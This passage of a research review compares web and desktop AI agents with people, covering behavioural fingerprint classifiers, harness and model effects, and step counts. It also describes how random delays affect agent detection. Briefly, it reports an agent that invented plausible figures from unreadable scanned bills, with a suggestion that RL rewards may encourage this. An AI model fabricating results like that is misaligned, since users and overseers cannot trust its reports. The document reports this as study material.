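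Studying a narrow sample of people probably matters little for some features, because a broader group would still not swipe a finger in a perfectly straight line or make taps that last almost no time. But a broader group might use software that produces agent-like input. Autofill and dictation can enter text without individual key presses, and someone who navigates by keyboard may barely move the mouse. Scrolling, pauses and corrections also depend on a person's age, skill and familiarity with the site, so a narrow sample can make agents look more distinctive than they are.

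The small sample also limits what the near-perfect scores can show about how often the classifier mistakes people for agents. Wang and colleagues had 546 recordings of human visits and reserved about a fifth of their data for testing, so the test set held roughly 109 human visits. Even if the classifier labelled all of these correctly, it could still wrongly flag up to about 2.7% of human visits, at 95% confidence. On a site with 9,900 human visits and 100 agent visits, that rate would mean flagging about 270 human visits along with the agent visits. The uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats all visits as independent even though each student made several.

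The laboratory conditions also made classification easier. The students followed set instructions on a simple test site and had little reason to hesitate over a purchase or compare prices. The agents received almost the same prompts hundreds of times. A classifier could therefore learn details of these tasks as well as general differences between agents and people.

Wang and colleagues tested this by training the classifier on two tasks and testing it on the third. With behavioural features alone, F1 fell from above 0.99 to between 0.63 and 0.80. With browser attributes added, it stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. Some of the drop may have come from confusing one agent with another, which would matter less for a website that only needs to tell agents from people. All seven agents jumped straight to their click targets, so they should still be distinguishable from people on a new task. But the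 scores don't show how many mistakes were between agents and how many were between agents and people.

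## How much of the signature comes from the model and how much from the software around it

FP-Agent, by Wang and colleagues, compares seven agent products, each with its own harness. If two of them scroll differently, the cause could be the model or the harness. Researchers can separate the two by holding one fixed and changing the other. If several models run in the same harness and browser on the same tasks, any consistent difference between their sessions must come from the models or the computers that run them. Running one model in several harnesses shows which differences come from the harness.

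*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks, divides the variation in benchmark scores among the model, the harness, the interaction between them and chance differences between repeated runs. An interaction means that changing the harness affects some models differently from others. The same split works for a behavioural fingerprint, a pattern in timing and actions regular enough to identify an agent or its model.

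### Fourteen models in one harness

*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models through Midscene.js, a harness that shows the model screenshots and turns its answers into Playwright commands. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, two versions of Gemini and open models with 7 to 106 billion parameters. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks once, with a fresh browser and the same time and step limits.

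A script on each page recorded clicks, key presses, scrolling and page changes. The team summarised each session in 41 features, such as the average pause between events, how far down the page the agent scrolled and what share of its clicks landed on links. They left out browser attributes and network data. They then trained an XGBoost classifier to identify the model behind each session, and tested it on tasks that weren't in the training data.

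| Task set | Website | Tasks per model | Average F1 | Lowest and highest F1 for one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHop (questions) | Wikipedia | 300 | 79% | 64–96% |
| FRAMES (questions) | Wikipedia | 300 | 75% | 53–97% |
| WebShop (shopping) | Amazon | 300 | 74% | 45–93% |
| DeepShop (shopping) | Amazon | 150 | 73% | 58–88% |

The paper's headline figure of 96% is the F1 for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on 2WikiMultiHop. The averages better show how identifiable models are in general. They are about ten times the 7% expected from guessing, so models behave differently when the harness is the same.

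The scores also depend on how many models the classifier chooses from. On 2WikiMultiHop, the average F1 was 97% with two candidates and 78% with all 14. Short sessions also make the model harder to identify. Across the four task sets, the average F1 was 27% after ten recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100.

### Pauses and choices

The classifier relied mostly on timing. On 2WikiMultiHop, the features that contributed most were how much the pauses varied, the average time between clicks and the time before the first action. When the team added random delays, a classifier trained on ordinary sessions did much worse, but retraining it on sessions with delays restored most of its performance. The retrained classifier relied more on how widely the clicks were spread across the screen, how often the agent pressed keys such as Enter, and how often it clicked links. It still used some timing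 features, so this test doesn't show how well actions alone identify a model.

The pauses don't come only from the model, either. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran most of the open models on their own processors and used the others through commercial services. The length of a pause in a GPT-5.4 session therefore depends partly on the speed of someone else's servers, which could change without any change to the model.

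To check this, the team ran three open models under two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, which handle the models' computations. They trained the classifier on sessions from one program and tested it on sessions from the other.

| Features used | Trained on vLLM, tested on SGLang | Trained on SGLang, tested on vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| All | 84% | 83% |
| Timing only | 85% | 80% |
| Actions only | 70% | 73% |

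Guessing would give about 33%, so actions identify these models fairly well without timing data. The models also remained mostly identifiable when the program changed, although training on both programs raised F1 to 94–97%. But the three models differ greatly in size (9, 26 and 106 billion parameters), which may make their speeds unusually easy to tell apart, and the team didn't vary the processors.

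Coding agents provide further evidence that choices identify models. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models three small programming problems, each in two versions. They recorded whether the agent tested its work after the last edit, how it reacted when a test failed for a temporary reason, and what it did when a test contradicted its instructions. Their method identified the right model in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the harness, without using response times. But some of its features describe what the agent wrote about its work, which a website would not receive. The researchers also had to build separate reference data for each of the three harnesses.

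### The same models in a second harness

Lugoloobi and colleagues used Browser Use to repeat their experiment with six of the models. Browser Use gives the model the page's HTML text as well as screenshots. Guessing among six models would score about 17%.

| Harness in training | Harness in testing | F1 on 2WikiMultiHop | F1 on WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midscene.js | Midscene.js | 81% | 83% |
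| Browser Use | Browser Use | 80% | 81% |
| Midscene.js | Browser Use | 10% | 16% |
| Browser Use | Midscene.js | 10% | 21% |
| Both | Midscene.js | 75% | 81% |
| Both | Browser Use | 78% | 74% |

The models were about equally identifiable in either harness, but a classifier trained on data from one was useless on the other. Training on data from both brought F1 back to 74–81%. The classifier therefore learns behavior specific to a combination of model and harness, such as GPT-5.4 in Midscene.js.

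A classifier can fail to transfer between harnesses even when the model contributes much of the signature. Suppose model A pauses for 4 seconds between clicks in one harness and model B pauses for 7. A classifier learns to label sessions "A" below 5.5 seconds and "B" above. A second harness adds 5 seconds of processing to every step, making the pauses 9 and 12 seconds. The models still differ by 3 seconds, but the classifier now labels every session "B". Its average F1 is 33%, below the 50% that guessing would give. Something similar may explain why two of the scores in the table are well below 17%.

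Lugoloobi and colleagues describe the fingerprint as an interaction between model and harness, in which the harness determines which actions are available and the model determines how they are used. This is plausible, since model A might be quick with HTML and slow with screenshots, while model B is the reverse. But transfer can also fail without an interaction in the strict sense used in *MedicalHarness*, as in the earlier example, where the harness delays both models equally. The results from Lugoloobi and colleagues can't distinguish these cases. Subtracting each harness's average from every feature before testing transfer would be one way to do so. If the harness only shifts all the models by the same amount, the classifier should then work in both harnesses.

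The fingerprint also depends on the task and the website. When the classifier was trained on one Wikipedia task set and tested on the other, average F1 fell to 41–50%. It was 53–56% between the two Amazon sets, and only 26–30% between the two websites. Qwen3.5-27B was an extreme case, with an F1 of 91% and 97% within the two Wikipedia sets but 2% or less across them. The fingerprint depends on the wording of the instructions as well. With four models on WebShop, changing the prompt cut F1 from 92% to 44%, and retraining the classifier on the new prompt raised it to 96%.

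### How large is the harness effect?

Studies of coding agents have compared the two effects more directly, although their numbers don't apply to phones or websites. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) measured how differently agents distribute their actions, such as reading a file or running a test, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). On this measure, running the same model in a different harness changed behaviour about as much (0.53) as switching to a different generation of the same model family (0.52). However, the harness comparison included Agentless, which follows a fixed 13-step procedure whatever the model does, so two ordinary harnesses might differ less.

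In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) compared which files each model chose when run in two different harnesses. GPT-5.4's choices differed noticeably between Codex and OpenCode in 93% of comparisons, while Claude Opus 4.6's differed noticeably between Claude Code and OpenCode in 19%. They conclude that the effect of the harness depends on the model. But the two models were tested in different pairs of harnesses, and Codex may be less like OpenCode than Claude Code is.

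*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by running two models in the same three harnesses, on 50 tasks. Each harness had its own pattern of failures with both models, so the pattern comes from the harness. Token use per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40, while success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points. Agents with similar success rates can therefore work in very different ways.

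### One model in three harnesses on the web

For web agents, the best evidence on the harness comes from Kang and colleagues, who ran AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern with the same model. Their other three agents, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each had a different model and harness. The researchers prompted all six agents to visit seven pages in a fixed order and perform one short interaction on each. The pages included near-identical sign-up forms, a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel, and a quiz whose visible answers didn't match the labels in the page's code.

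The team trained separate classifiers on four kinds of signal: the settings a browser offers when it opens an encrypted connection (TLS), the headers it sends with each request (HTTP), request timing, and behaviour on the page.

| Signal | F1 for the three agents with the same model | F1 for Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT | F1 for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request timing | 72–79% | 90–95% | 54% |
| TLS settings | 57–98% | 0–48% | 97% |
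| HTTP headers | 97–100% | 0–56% | 95% |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% | 100% | 100% |

HTTP headers almost perfectly distinguished the three agents that shared a model, but often failed to distinguish the three that had different models. Headers come from the browser and the surrounding software, so they reveal little about the model. One of the TLS signals, the order in which the browser lists its encryption methods, probably reflects the host machine's processor, which is part of neither the model nor the surrounding software.

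The harness also influenced what the agents did. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the hidden button. Skyvern did not, though it used the same model. One likely reason is that agents that read a page's underlying structure can find a button that isn't visible in a screenshot. Skyvern also skipped the final page in all 30 of its runs, as did Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Kang and colleagues suggest that these four plan the whole list of pages in advance and tend to drop the last one, whereas AutoGen and Browser Use decide step by step. An observer might easily blame the model or its training for these differences in workflow.

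Both studies find that changing the harness changes the signature even when the model stays the same. They differ on timing, which was the strongest signal for Lugoloobi and colleagues but weaker than page behaviour for Kang and colleagues. The study designs can explain this difference. In a shared harness, all the models click and type through the same code, so the pauses stand out. When the harnesses differ, one agent enters text key by key and another fills the field directly, which is enough to tell them apart.

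Kang and colleagues' perfect scores come from a small test that used the same seven pages and the same prompt throughout. Even with no errors in 30 human visits, the classifier's true error rate on people could be close to 10%. The team also didn't test it on new tasks or later versions of the agents.

### Does GUI training make a model easier to identify?

One of Lugoloobi and colleagues' 14 models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, is a GUI specialist. The classifier identified it unusually well, with an F1 of 92% on WebShop, 91% on 2WikiMultiHop, 90% on FRAMES and 83% on DeepShop. But it identified some general models at least as well. Its F1 averaged 93% over the four task sets for Seed-2.0-Lite and 90% for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 89% for UI-TARS.

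UI-TARS was more unusual in how well its fingerprint carried over to new tasks. When the classifier was trained on one task set and tested on the other from the same website, F1 for UI-TARS was 71–83%, compared with an average of 41–56% across models. Seed-2.0-Lite, which the team classes as a general model, did about as well, at 70–91%. Specialised training could have given UI-TARS habits that persist from task to task, but this result doesn't establish that.

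UI-TARS could also be distinctive because it failed so often. It answered only 10 of the 75 FRAMES test questions within the 40-turn limit, and got two right. The classifier may partly have learned to recognize an agent that is stuck, or one working in a harness that doesn't suit its training.

Lugoloobi and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's accuracy on FRAMES and how easily it could be identified on the same tasks, as measured by F1 (a correlation of 0.14). If better agents were generally easier to identify, RL might strengthen fingerprints by raising success rates, as it usually does.

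| Model | Correct answers on FRAMES | F1 for identifying it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 53% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 3% | 90% |

With only 14 models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible. The correlation also compares different models, and training could make a single model both more capable and more distinctive without producing any pattern across models from different developers.

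A direct test would compare a model with and without GUI training, but the study has no such pair. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL, which isn't among the 14. The study does include Qwen3-VL models, but they belong to a later generation. The general models can't serve as an untrained group either, because developers such as Anthropic and Google also offer general models for computer use. Running Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS in the same harness on the same processors would help, but it would measure the effect of all the GUI training together rather than RL alone. The before-and-after training reports compare stages of training but don't test whether a classifier can tell the stages apart.

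There is some indirect evidence that training leaves recognisable habits. On WebShop, the classifier identified the two Qwen3-VL models with F1 scores of 74% and 75%, but F1 for Qwen3-VL rose to 91% when the classifier only had to identify the model family. It had apparently often confused the two models, which suggests that models developed together can behave alike. The two Qwen3.5 models don't fit this pattern, with F1 scores of 74% and 82% separately and 80% as a family.

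Oderinwale reports that a coding model fine-tuned on Claude 3.7's recorded attempts differed from Claude by 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, about half the typical distance between other pairs. This suggests that a model can pick up another's working habits by imitation. But the comparison doesn't include the model before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much the training changed its behavior. The training was also supervised fine-tuning rather than RL.

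### Different from other models, or different from people?

Lugoloobi and colleagues recorded no human visitors. They assume that the website's operator already knows the visitor is an agent and wants to identify the underlying model. A high F1 in their study therefore doesn't mean that an agent is easy to distinguish from a person.

A feature that helps tell models apart can also make one of them harder to tell from a person. Suppose most models pause for 5 to 10 seconds between clicks, while one model and most people pause for about a second. The fast model's pauses make it the easiest to pick out among the models and the hardest to tell from a person. Other features distinguish agents from people but not from each other. In FP-Agent, for example, the pointers of all seven agents jumped straight to the place they clicked.

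How distinctive a model looks also depends on which others are in the comparison. Lugoloobi and colleagues left each model out of training in turn and tested whether the classifier could flag its sessions as unfamiliar. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen session from the omitted model gets a higher unfamiliarity score than one from a model in the training data, where 0.5 is chance. Most models scored above 0.6. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was included in training, scored only 0.38 to 0.47 on three of the four task sets. When it was left out, the classifier tended to attribute its sessions to other models. A classifier trained only on agents could likewise mistake people's sessions for those of agents.

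Kang and colleagues included people, but all 30 used the same laptop, so the network signals partly identified that computer. When they removed the features most likely to reveal the device or connection, F1 for people fell from 97% to 84% with TLS settings and from 95% to 94% with HTTP headers. Behaviour on the page still identified every person correctly.

Studies of RL therefore need to measure how much an agent differs from other models separately from how much it differs from people. If training gave an agent a habit that no other model has, such as always checking a shopping basket before finishing, the agent would become easier to identify. Whether it also became less like a person would depend on how often people check their baskets.

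## Routes, corrections and step counts compared with people's

Two visitors to a shopping site can share a habit, such as checking the basket before paying, even if one uses a mouse and the other a keyboard. To compare such habits, researchers need a way to describe behavior that doesn't depend on particular keys and clicks. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides one, MAP (Multi-level Action Parsing), and uses it to compare agents with people on the same desktop tasks.

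### The people and the agents

The recordings come from the dataset described in *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026). Eight sighted people and eight people who are blind or have low vision each attempted 60 everyday tasks in Windows, such as adding a 10-inch frying pan to a basket on Walmart's website. They could look up instructions online if they got stuck. Agents then attempted the same tasks. The default agent could use a mouse and keyboard. Another version could use only the keyboard, as people with screen readers usually do, but it still received full screenshots.

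MAP's comparison covers 30 of the 60 tasks. Its agents almost certainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model from September 2025. The MAP paper doesn't name the model, but the dataset paper tested only that model and Qwen3-VL-32B, and Claude's action counts are the closer match. In MAP, the keyboard-only agent performed three times as many actions as the default one. Across all 60 tasks, Claude's keyboard-only version performed about twice as many actions as its default version, while Qwen's performed far fewer. Neither paper explains how Anthropic trained Claude or includes a version without RL, so the comparison can show how this agent differed from people but not whether RL caused the differences.

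### Four levels and three measures

MAP labels every recorded action at four levels. Applied to the alarm task, the labels might look like this:

| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | The physical input | A click |
| Functions and consequences | What the input acts on and what changes as a result | Selecting a list item, which opens a dialog box |
| Methods | The procedure that a run of actions carries out | Editing the 7:00 alarm in the clock app |
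| Goals | The outcome of one or more methods | Moving the alarm to 6:30 |

Fixed rules assign the operations and functions, and Claude Sonnet 5 assigns the other labels. It chooses each method from a list of 13, including "open", "edit", "search" and "verify", so the same procedure should get the same label in every recording, but there is no fixed list for goals. On 30 recordings that the researchers also labelled by hand, Claude's method labels matched theirs for about 80% of actions. Most of the disagreements they inspected concerned where one method ended and the next began.

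The team compared pairs of recordings in three ways. For sequence similarity, they lined up the two lists of labels and measured the share of positions that matched. For pattern similarity, they counted single labels and runs of two or three consecutive labels, then compared the two sets of counts using cosine similarity, with more weight on the longer runs.

Suppose a person points, clicks, points, clicks and presses two keys, while an agent clicks twice and presses four keys. Their similarity is 77 out of 100 for single labels but only 46 for pairs of labels, because the person alternates between pointing and clicking, but the agent doesn't.

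Effort similarity compares how many actions and how much time each recording devotes to each label:

effort similarity = 100 · exp( −(1/100) · Σ (d_actions + 1)(d_time + 1) )

The sum covers every label in either recording. Each d is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two recordings' totals, after adding 1 to both, so it is zero when the totals are equal. Even identical recordings score below 100, because each label still adds 1 to the sum. Two identical recordings with 10 labels score 90, and two with 40 score 67. Effort scores are therefore more meaningful within one level than across levels with different numbers of labels.

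### Different operations, similar methods

The table shows average pattern similarity. The paper scores functions and consequences in two ways, so that level has two rows.

| Level | Among sighted users | Default agent and sighted users | Blind and sighted users | Keyboard-only agent and sighted users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 86.2 | 42.8 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| Functions and consequences (a) | 72.1 | 51.1 | 41.1 | 33.9 |
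| Functions and consequences (b) | 61.1 | 41.5 | 27.7 | 24.0 |
| Methods | 76.8 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| Goals | 77.5 | 77.5 | 74.7 | 68.3 |

(The paper's main text gives 76.8 for goals among sighted users, but its full results give 77.5.)

Sighted users' raw operations were much more similar to each other's than to the default agent's. This gap in similarity was small for methods and absent for goals. The agent and sighted users also used the same methods in similar proportions. "Open" made up 36.8% of the agent's methods and 38.4% of sighted users', and "edit" made up 18.4% and 17.7%, respectively.

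The default agent's operations resembled sighted users' operations more closely than blind users' did. A detector that treated difference from sighted mouse users as a sign of automation would therefore flag blind people before it flagged this agent.

Some of the gap in operations may come from the harness. Pointing made up 33% of sighted users' operations, and a harness that moves the pointer straight to each target, as those in FP-Agent did, would record less pointing. Restricting the agent to the keyboard removed most of the gap with the corresponding human group, blind users. Its pattern similarity with them was 88.7, compared with 93.8 among blind users themselves. But a high score was easy to get because the agent and the blind users both relied on only two kinds of operation, key presses and shortcuts.

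The agreement on methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. The keyboard-only agent completed only 42% of the full set of tasks, yet its methods were about as similar to sighted users' as the default agent's were. With so few possible labels, most attempts at the same task look alike. The labelling instructions also tell the model to count corrections, retries and pauses as part of the method they support, so someone who edits an alarm perfectly and someone who gets it wrong twice can both be labelled "edit".

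The default agent used methods similar to those of sighted users but divided its time and actions among those methods differently. Its effort similarity with sighted users was 68.5 for methods, compared with 78.1 among the users themselves.

### Corrections, help-seeking and checks

The clearest difference was in typing. Entering text in a text area made up 27.1% of the default agent's patterns at the level of functions and consequences, compared with 10.4% for sighted users. When the agent stopped typing, it next selected something 86% of the time and navigated 2% of the time, compared with 44% and 47% for sighted users. The agent tended to type a whole text and then click, while people mixed typing with moving around the screen.

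The MAP team also concludes that agents made fewer corrections and recoveries, but reports this as a general finding, without a rate. In the dataset paper, blind users tended to fix a mistake where it happened, by selecting the right item or repeating the last step, while the keyboard-only agent more often restarted a long sequence. The agents' interface prevents most typing slips, which may explain part of the difference.

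Agents often left out side goals such as looking for help or closing extra windows and tabs. The people who looked for help were mainly blind participants, some of whom used a screen reader's built-in assistant. Sighted users' side goals more often involved checking results and managing windows.

The evidence that the default agent had fewer goals overall is weak. The paper reports 45 different goals for the agent and 86 for sighted users, but the agent attempted each of the 30 tasks once, while the eight sighted users made 240 attempts in total. The agent therefore averaged at least 1.5 goals per attempt, close to the human average of about 1.6. The keyboard-only agent did have fewer, at 1.17 per attempt.

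The default agent verified its work more often than sighted users did, while sighted users more often moved or dismissed things on the screen. But checking didn't always prevent agents from leaving a task unfinished. In the dataset paper, they repeatedly completed every intermediate step and then failed to press Save, Apply or Done. MAP can miss this kind of failure because a goal label describes what the actions seem intended to achieve, whether or not they achieve it. The default agent's last goal matched people's most common last goal in 96.7% of its attempts, although it completed only 78% of the full set of tasks.

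### Recognising an agent from its methods

The MAP team also trained a classifier to identify which of the 16 people or two agents had produced a recording, and tested it on tasks that weren't in its training data. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

| Description of the recording | All 18 sources | The two agents | Sighted users | Blind users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions and consequences | 43.3% | 83.3% | 32.5% | 44.2% |
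| Methods | 13.0% | 20.0% | 8.3% | 15.8% |

The classifier's overall accuracy was 25.4% when it used only raw operations. Adding what each action did and changed made the sources easier to identify, but grouping actions into methods then hid most of the differences. The agents were much easier to recognise than individual people at the more detailed level. At the method level, the classifier identified only 12 of the agents' 60 recordings, which is still more than chance.

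This result concerns what someone could learn from a recording that contains only method labels. The researchers suggest such recordings as a possible way to share data more privately. A website that records the original clicks and key presses can still use that extra detail. The test doesn't measure how well a detector separates agents from people in general, because it also counts confusing one person with another as an error.

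### The earlier study of people at work

MAP extends a comparison in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025). That study recorded 48 attempts by hired professionals and 64 by agents at 16 longer tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the coding agent OpenHands with two different models. A language model divided each recording into steps, described the purpose of each step in ordinary language, and matched people's steps with agents' steps.

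People and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, and the matching steps were in the same order 99.8% of the time. But the agents used programs in 93.8% of cases, even for design work that people did visually. When steps were compared in finer detail, the agents matched 34.9% of the steps taken by people who also used programs, but only 7.1% of the steps taken by people who didn't.

As with Qwen-UI-Agent's commands, this depended on the tools that developers provided. The study does not include earlier versions of the same models, so it cannot show whether training affected how often agents chose those tools.

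People's workflows also changed when they used AI. Those who handed whole tasks to an AI tool spent more of their time reviewing and debugging. They shared only 40.3% of their workflow with people working unaided, who shared 84.0% with one another. By this measure, someone supervising an AI tool may work less like other people than an agent does. However, judging by the reported percentages, only about three of the 48 human recordings showed someone handing whole tasks to an AI tool.

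### Are agents unnaturally efficient?

On tasks that both completed, Wang, Shao and colleagues' agents used 96.4% fewer actions and took 88.3% less time than the professionals. The gap in actions may not mean that the agents took more direct routes, because the two groups' actions were not the same size. An agent could write an entire file in one action, while the human recordings divided typing into short phrases. The researchers had already reduced the average human recording from 5,831 actions to 981 by merging consecutive key presses and scrolls, so the size of the gap depends heavily on how they counted.

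Most studies that compare more similar steps find that agents take longer routes than the human reference. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026), in *OSWorld-Human*, wrote out a short human route for each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld and compared them with the published attempts of 16 agents. The latest version of the paper says that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary, while an earlier version says 1.4 to 2.7. The change comes largely from a new scoring formula:

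score = average( human steps / agent steps, or 0 after a failure ) × ( 1 − average steps in failed attempts / step limit )

The earlier version reported the first part separately, while the latest multiplies it by a penalty for long failures. Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 had the highest score, 15.6%, and completed 41.4% of tasks. Dividing 41.4 by 15.6 gives 2.7. The 4.3 comes from a stricter count that treats several actions as one step if a person could perform them without looking at a new screen. Without the penalty for failures, the agent scored 28.2% on the first count and 17.4% on the stricter one, which gives ratios of 1.5 and 2.4. These ratios better estimate how long its successful routes were.

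The same calculation gives 1.7 for Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 and 1.8 for the GUI specialist UI-TARS-1.5. These figures don't suggest that specialised training produced unusually short routes, but each agent completed a different set of tasks and UI-TARS-1.5 had a higher step limit.

Two computer science students wrote the routes to be as short as a person could reasonably manage, with keyboard shortcuts where useful. Most people would probably take a longer route on their first attempt, so these ratios don't show that the agents took more steps than ordinary people would.

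*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic human baseline. The researchers asked people who had never used the test applications to complete 136 simple tasks, such as picking a date, and 90 complex ones, such as copying data between business systems. People averaged 5.6 steps on the simple tasks and 41.4 on the complex ones.

| Agent | Steps relative to people, simple tasks | Steps relative to people, complex tasks |
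|---|---|---|
| UiPath's agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| UiPath's agent with GPT-5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| UiPath's agent with GPT-5 mini | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| OpenAI's computer-use preview | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.1 |

On simple tasks, changing the planning model in UiPath's agent made less difference than switching to Claude's system. The harness may explain this, but the systems also used different models. The results for complex tasks are harder to interpret because agents completed only 9–19% of them, compared with 61% for people. If the ratios include only successful attempts, they mostly describe the easier tasks.

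Agents can also complete tasks in about as many steps as people. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested six web agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. It compared the number of steps in each successful attempt with the number a human annotator had needed. OpenAI's Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the annotators, while the other agents took about the same number.

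Operator was also the most successful agent, completing 61% of tasks, so its average may include harder tasks on which agents tend to take indirect routes. But Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56% without such long routes. Xue and colleagues attribute Operator's extra steps to how much it explored websites. It also rechecked the task's requirements and corrected missing filters, so its longer routes came partly from habits that helped it succeed.

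These ratios leave out failed attempts. For Operator, Claude Computer Use 3.7 and Browser Use, failed attempts took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones, mainly because of repeated actions and unexpected pop-ups.

All these ratios describe agents from 2025 or earlier. The most recent model in this group of studies is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the *A11y-CUA Dataset* paper compared with the eight sighted participants:

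| Average per task | Sighted users | Default agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse clicks | 19.0 | 18.0 |
| Character keys | 14.6 | 44.6 |
| Arrow and Tab keys | 5.5 | 22.5 |
| Keyboard shortcuts | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Drags | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| All mouse and keyboard actions | 73 | 105 |
| Time | 92 seconds | 325 seconds |

(The total is larger than the sum of the rows above it because it includes scrolling and counts pressing and releasing a mouse button separately.)

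The agent used about 1.4 times as many actions as people. It clicked about as often as they did, and the extra actions were all on the keyboard. The average may be misleading, because the standard deviation of the agent's keyboard actions was 259 per task, nearly four times the mean of 67. If one task with about 2,000 key presses caused all of that variation, the agent would have averaged only about 71 actions on the other 59 tasks, slightly fewer than people. The published averages don't show whether this happened, so they don't establish that the agent took a longer route on a typical task.

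### Direct and long-winded in the same task

An agent can be more direct than people in one way and less direct in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often typed long web addresses in full, which skips the pages in between but takes many key presses. People usually copied and pasted where they could. The agent also clicked through menus where some people used a shortcut, even though the shortcut was available to it.

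The step count can obscure how the agent differs from people. In the dataset's default condition, the agent had a limit of 50 steps, yet the computer recorded an average of 105 mouse and keyboard actions. Typing a 60-character address counts as one step for the agent but 60 key presses on the computer.

This could matter when developers reward short paths. If the reward counts the model's outputs, typing that address counts as one step and clicking through three pages counts as three. Training would then favour typing, even though a record of keyboard and mouse activity would show typing as the longer sequence. Whether Anthropic used such a reward for Sonnet 4.5 is unknown, so this is only one possible explanation for the agent's long stretches of typing.

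A route can also be short because the agent skipped part of the work. Wang, Shao and colleagues describe an agent that couldn't read scanned bills, so it invented plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet. They suggest that RL may encourage this behaviour if the reward checks only that an output exists, but they didn't test this. A reward that checked the figures against the bills would not favour this shortcut.

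Mistakes increase an agent's step count. In one of the agents that Abhyankar and colleagues studied in detail, 23% of errors came from failing to locate things correctly on the screen, and these errors added as many as 30 steps to a single task. So an agent may choose a sensible route and still take many more actions than a person because it keeps missing a button.

The gap between agents and people can also be larger in time than in steps. The default Claude agent used 1.4 times as many actions as sighted people but took 3.5 times as long. In an older example from Abhyankar and colleagues, an agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, a task they estimate would take a person less than 30 seconds.

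Most of that time goes on calls to the model. In Agent S2, planning and reviewing each action took 87% of the time, while taking screenshots and carrying out actions took about 3%. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones because the harness sent the model a growing history of the task. So an agent may slow down during a long task even if its actions don't get more complicated.

People vary a lot too. On the frying-pan task, one sighted participant used search and a few precise clicks, finishing in 40 actions and 35 seconds. Another browsed and scrolled, taking 291 actions and 94 seconds. When moving a file, one person dragged it, which took 10 actions and 26 seconds, while another used menus, which took 14 actions but only 21 seconds.

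The difference between those two shoppers is much larger than the average gap between sighted people and the agent, so the total number of actions would be a poor way to recognise this agent. It differed more clearly in its mix of actions and the time it took.

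## Experiments that train for human-likeness as well as success

Developers can train an agent to behave more like people by restricting it to actions that people take, penalising departures from those actions, or rewarding matches with recorded choices. Researchers have tried all three methods in simulations of hands, games, driving and shopping. Several studies measured both success and resemblance to people, so their results show when increasing one reduces the other.

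### Hand movements learned from people

In November 2025, Guo and colleagues tested agents that control a simulated robotic hand in four tasks: opening a door, hammering a nail, twirling a pen and moving a ball. In ordinary RL, the agent chooses new joint positions at every time step. Their method, macro action quantization (MAQ), cuts recordings of people into runs of nine actions. A neural network compresses these runs into a numbered list called a codebook, in which each entry stands for a kind of human movement. During RL, the agent only picks a number. The network turns that number and the hand's current state into nine actions, and the agent carries out all nine before choosing again. MAQ keeps the same reward but gives the agent fewer options.

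The team measured resemblance partly with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two sequences until they line up as well as possible, so a slow and a fast version of the same movement count as close. In the table, a score of 1 means the agent's trajectories are as close to people's as people's are to each other, and 0 means they are no closer than a random agent's. The figures are averages over the four tasks.

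| Training | Human-likeness, without MAQ | Human-likeness, with MAQ | Success, without MAQ | Success, with MAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 0.21 | 0.63 | 14% | 39% |
| SAC | −0.49 | 0.56 | 19% | 28% |
| RLPD | 0.10 | 0.56 | 68% | 52% |
| Imitation only | 0.16 | – | 11% | – |

SAC is the only one of the three RL algorithms that learned without human demonstrations, and its movements were further from people's than random movements were. Of the other two, IQL came slightly closer to people than pure imitation did on all four of the team's distance measures, and RLPD was further away on all four.

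MAQ improved the success rates of the two weaker algorithms but lowered that of the strongest, RLPD. RLPD's success rate fell from 100% to 56% at hammering and from 62% to 42% at pen twirling, and barely changed at door opening. A likely explanation is that the codebook helps an agent that explores poorly, because every option in it is a plausible movement, but also rules out effective movements that nobody made in the recordings.

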